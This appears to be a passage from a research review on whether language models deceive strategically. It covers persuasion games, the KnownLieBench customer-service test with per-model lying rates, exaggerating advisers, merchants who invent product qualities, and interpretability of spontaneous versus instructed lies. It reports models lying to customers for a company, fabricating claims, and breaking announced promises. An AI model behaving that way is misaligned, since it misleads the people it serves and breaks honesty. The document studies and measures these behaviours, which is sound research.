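In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) let reward determine how much a sender would lie. They used three games similar to the prosecutor and judge game. In one, a professor writes recommendation letters and gets a reward of 1 for every student hired. A third of the students are strong, and an employer gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one.

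An honest professor places a third of the students, but one who also praises half of the weak students can place two thirds, for the same reason that the prosecutor could win 60 convictions.

Li and colleagues searched for instructions, such as what tone a letter should take, that increased each side's reward, without retraining the models that played these roles. They showed the employer the key parts of the professor's instructions. The professor ended up behaving roughly as theory predicts, honest about strong students and dishonest about some weak ones. In a longer version, the same employer remembered earlier letters. The professor began honestly, then lied more as lying increased its reward, until the employer retaliated. The lying rate eventually settled at a fairly low level.

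Here deception rose when it brought a higher payoff and fell when it brought a lower one. But the search, not the model that wrote the letters, responded to the payoffs. A search can find lies that raise the payoff by trial and error, even if no model predicts anyone's beliefs. One part of the method does predict how the receiver will act, and penalises messages that the receiver would do better to ignore. Removing this part changed the lying rate considerably, but the designers had built that prediction in. They also added a step that pushed the sender to hide more, because models trained to be honest were slow to find evasive messages. Removing that step changed the result little.

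### Lying for an employer

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) provides the clearest comparison between requested and unrequested lies. It introduces a test called KnownLieBench, in which a model acts as a customer-service agent for a company that would rather not pay. In one case, a customer is entitled to a refund to her card.

Before each conversation, the same model answers a neutral question about what the customer is owed. The researchers count a lie only if the model answered correctly, which rules out false denials made because it didn't know the rule. The agent then gets either a business objective that never mentions lying or an explicit instruction to deny the claim and give a false reason. The table shows how often five of the eighteen models lied, averaged over three kinds of customer.

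| Model | Released | Business objective only | Told to lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2026 | 4% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 53% | 86% |

Across all eighteen models, the average rate of lying was about 25% when lying merely suited the company and about 69% when the models were explicitly told to lie. MiniMax-M2.7 can clearly lie but seldom does so without being told to, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro lies in about half of the conversations where lying merely suits the company. The two models would have looked almost the same in an experiment that used only explicit instructions.

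The incentive is only a sentence in a prompt, and its size never changes, so the test can't show whether a model lies more when more is at stake. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave some open models a little extra training that favoured the company's preferred outcomes, but this didn't significantly increase their lying.

KnownLieBench also varies how much the customer trusts the agent. Among the eleven models that lied most, the share of unrequested lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with suspicious customers to 58% with trusting ones. Yet these models lied to both at about the same rate, 38%. An agent that predicted the customer's reaction should have lied less to a customer who was likely to check. But nobody told the agents how trusting each customer was, and they had at most ten turns to work it out. The similar rates are therefore only weak evidence that the agents weren't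 modelling the customer's beliefs.

### Exaggeration that follows the payoff

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave models the biased adviser's problem to vary the payoff precisely. In this problem, the sender knows the right level, t, but wants the receiver to choose t + b. They tested four older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B) and four newer ones that reason before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). They left Llama out of the pooled results because it broke the required format too often.

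The models reported t exactly when there was no bias and generally reported t + b when there was one. At a bias of 0.01, for example, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of t + b. The exaggeration therefore grew with the sender's bias, as the first test requires.

The models gained nothing by biasing their messages. The receiver was a statistical program fitted to each model's messages, so it could subtract the bias and choose t.

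Reporting t + b would be the best lie to tell a listener who takes numbers literally, so the models may have been planning for such a listener. But a model that doesn't consider the listener's beliefs could send the same number just by naming the outcome it wants. It made almost no difference whether the prompts stressed payoffs or honesty, which favours this simpler explanation.

The researchers then told the models how many intervals the most informative equilibrium has. The newer models stated a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and the bias, while the older ones almost never did. Using the hint nearly always left the sender worse off, because this receiver could already undo the exaggeration. As Hasani Balyani and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if being vague benefited the sender.

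Other experiments have varied the stakes less precisely. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models acted as merchants who could invent qualities for their goods. They invented them 82% to 99% of the time when the main pressure was to win sales and the prompt didn't ask for honesty. Polite requests, strict orders and ethical appeals made little difference. A warning that described a penalty to the merchant's reputation cut the rate to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025, but only to 81% and 72% for the Gemma and Llama models. The two stronger models responded to the penalty, as the break-even rule predicts, although the warning may also have worked as a firmer instruction not to lie.

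The simulated traders in *Language-Action Decoupling* (2026) withheld information in 1.7% of cases without pressure and 6.1% with it. More severe pressure had no clear further effect, so the traders seem to have been reacting to the presence of pressure more than calculating what they would gain by withholding information.

### A target who already knows

Few experiments change only what the target knows. Shkolnikov did so with two families of open models, using guessing games and simulated stock trading, and looked at both the answers the models rated most likely and the answers they gave. These can differ because a model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can give a false answer even when it rated the true one more likely.

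Changing what the recipient knew affected how strongly the models favoured deceptive answers. This is direct evidence for the second test and is hard to explain as mere inaccuracy. In other parts of the same experiments, the models' behaviour looked deceptive but lacked the mechanism it seemed to imply. Shkolnikov also warns that a model can be sensitive to the benefit of misleading someone without having come up with the aim of doing so.

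### Imitation, role-play and error

Human writing often describes people who lie for money, lie more when the stakes are high, and don't bother lying to someone who knows the truth. A model that imitates them could reproduce the first two patterns without working out what anyone believes. Imitating people and calculating the value of each lie lead to different behavior when a familiar kind of lie brings no gain. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competing for contracts deceived in most cases by default. When given explicit permission to deceive, they fabricated more but didn't win more often. An agent calculating the value of each lie would have had no reason to tell the extra ones.

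Passing a test of reasoning about beliefs doesn't rule out imitation. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Thilo Hagendorff showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could carry out simple deceptive strategies that an older GPT-3 model could not. Shkolnikov points out that Hagendorff's prompts stated who knew what and supplied the goal that deception would serve.

*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) examines the internal workings of Qwen2.5-14B, with some checks on Gemma 2 27B, both from 2024. When the models answered questions about false beliefs, they relied partly on a general mechanism that detects when any representation, such as an out-of-date photograph, no longer matches the world. Relying on such a mechanism needn't stop a model from exploiting beliefs, since the buyer in the fruit shop also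 has no special faculty for reading minds and only applies Bayes' rule to the seller. But a correct answer about a false belief is poor evidence that the model is following another agent's reasoning.

Role-play is harder to exclude because nearly every experiment gives the model a role. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a description of a situation may change what a model believes, prompt it to act out a character, or give it a real incentive to mislead, and that an observer can't easily tell which has happened. An agent's restraint can be just as hard to explain. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents in a game about sustainability gave false signals about their intentions but almost never used backstabbing, the worst kind of lie in the game. They may have feared retaliation, an idea they could have picked up from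 game theory in their training text, or the pattern may have emerged in some other way.

Some evidence suggests that lies a model tells on request differ internally from lies it tells unasked. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared the two in Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024. For each kind, Luikham found the direction in the model's internal activity that separates deceptive answers from honest ones. The two directions had a similarity of about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. If other models are similar, experiments that ask for deception give only partial information about unrequested deception.

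Some apparent lies are mistakes. Shkolnikov gives the example of a model that agrees to pick a secret number and later says it was 7. If the researchers rerun only the final answer, the model may name a different number, because it had never settled on one and so had nothing to hide. Broken promises can also be mistakes. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) counts a model as lying whenever its action differs from what it publicly announced, whether or not it planned to break its word. To help tell these cases apart, a judge rates how aware of the deception the model seems in its written reasoning, on a five-level scale. An agent that doesn't notice it is breaking its word may still profit from the other players' trust, but it can't have planned to exploit that trust.
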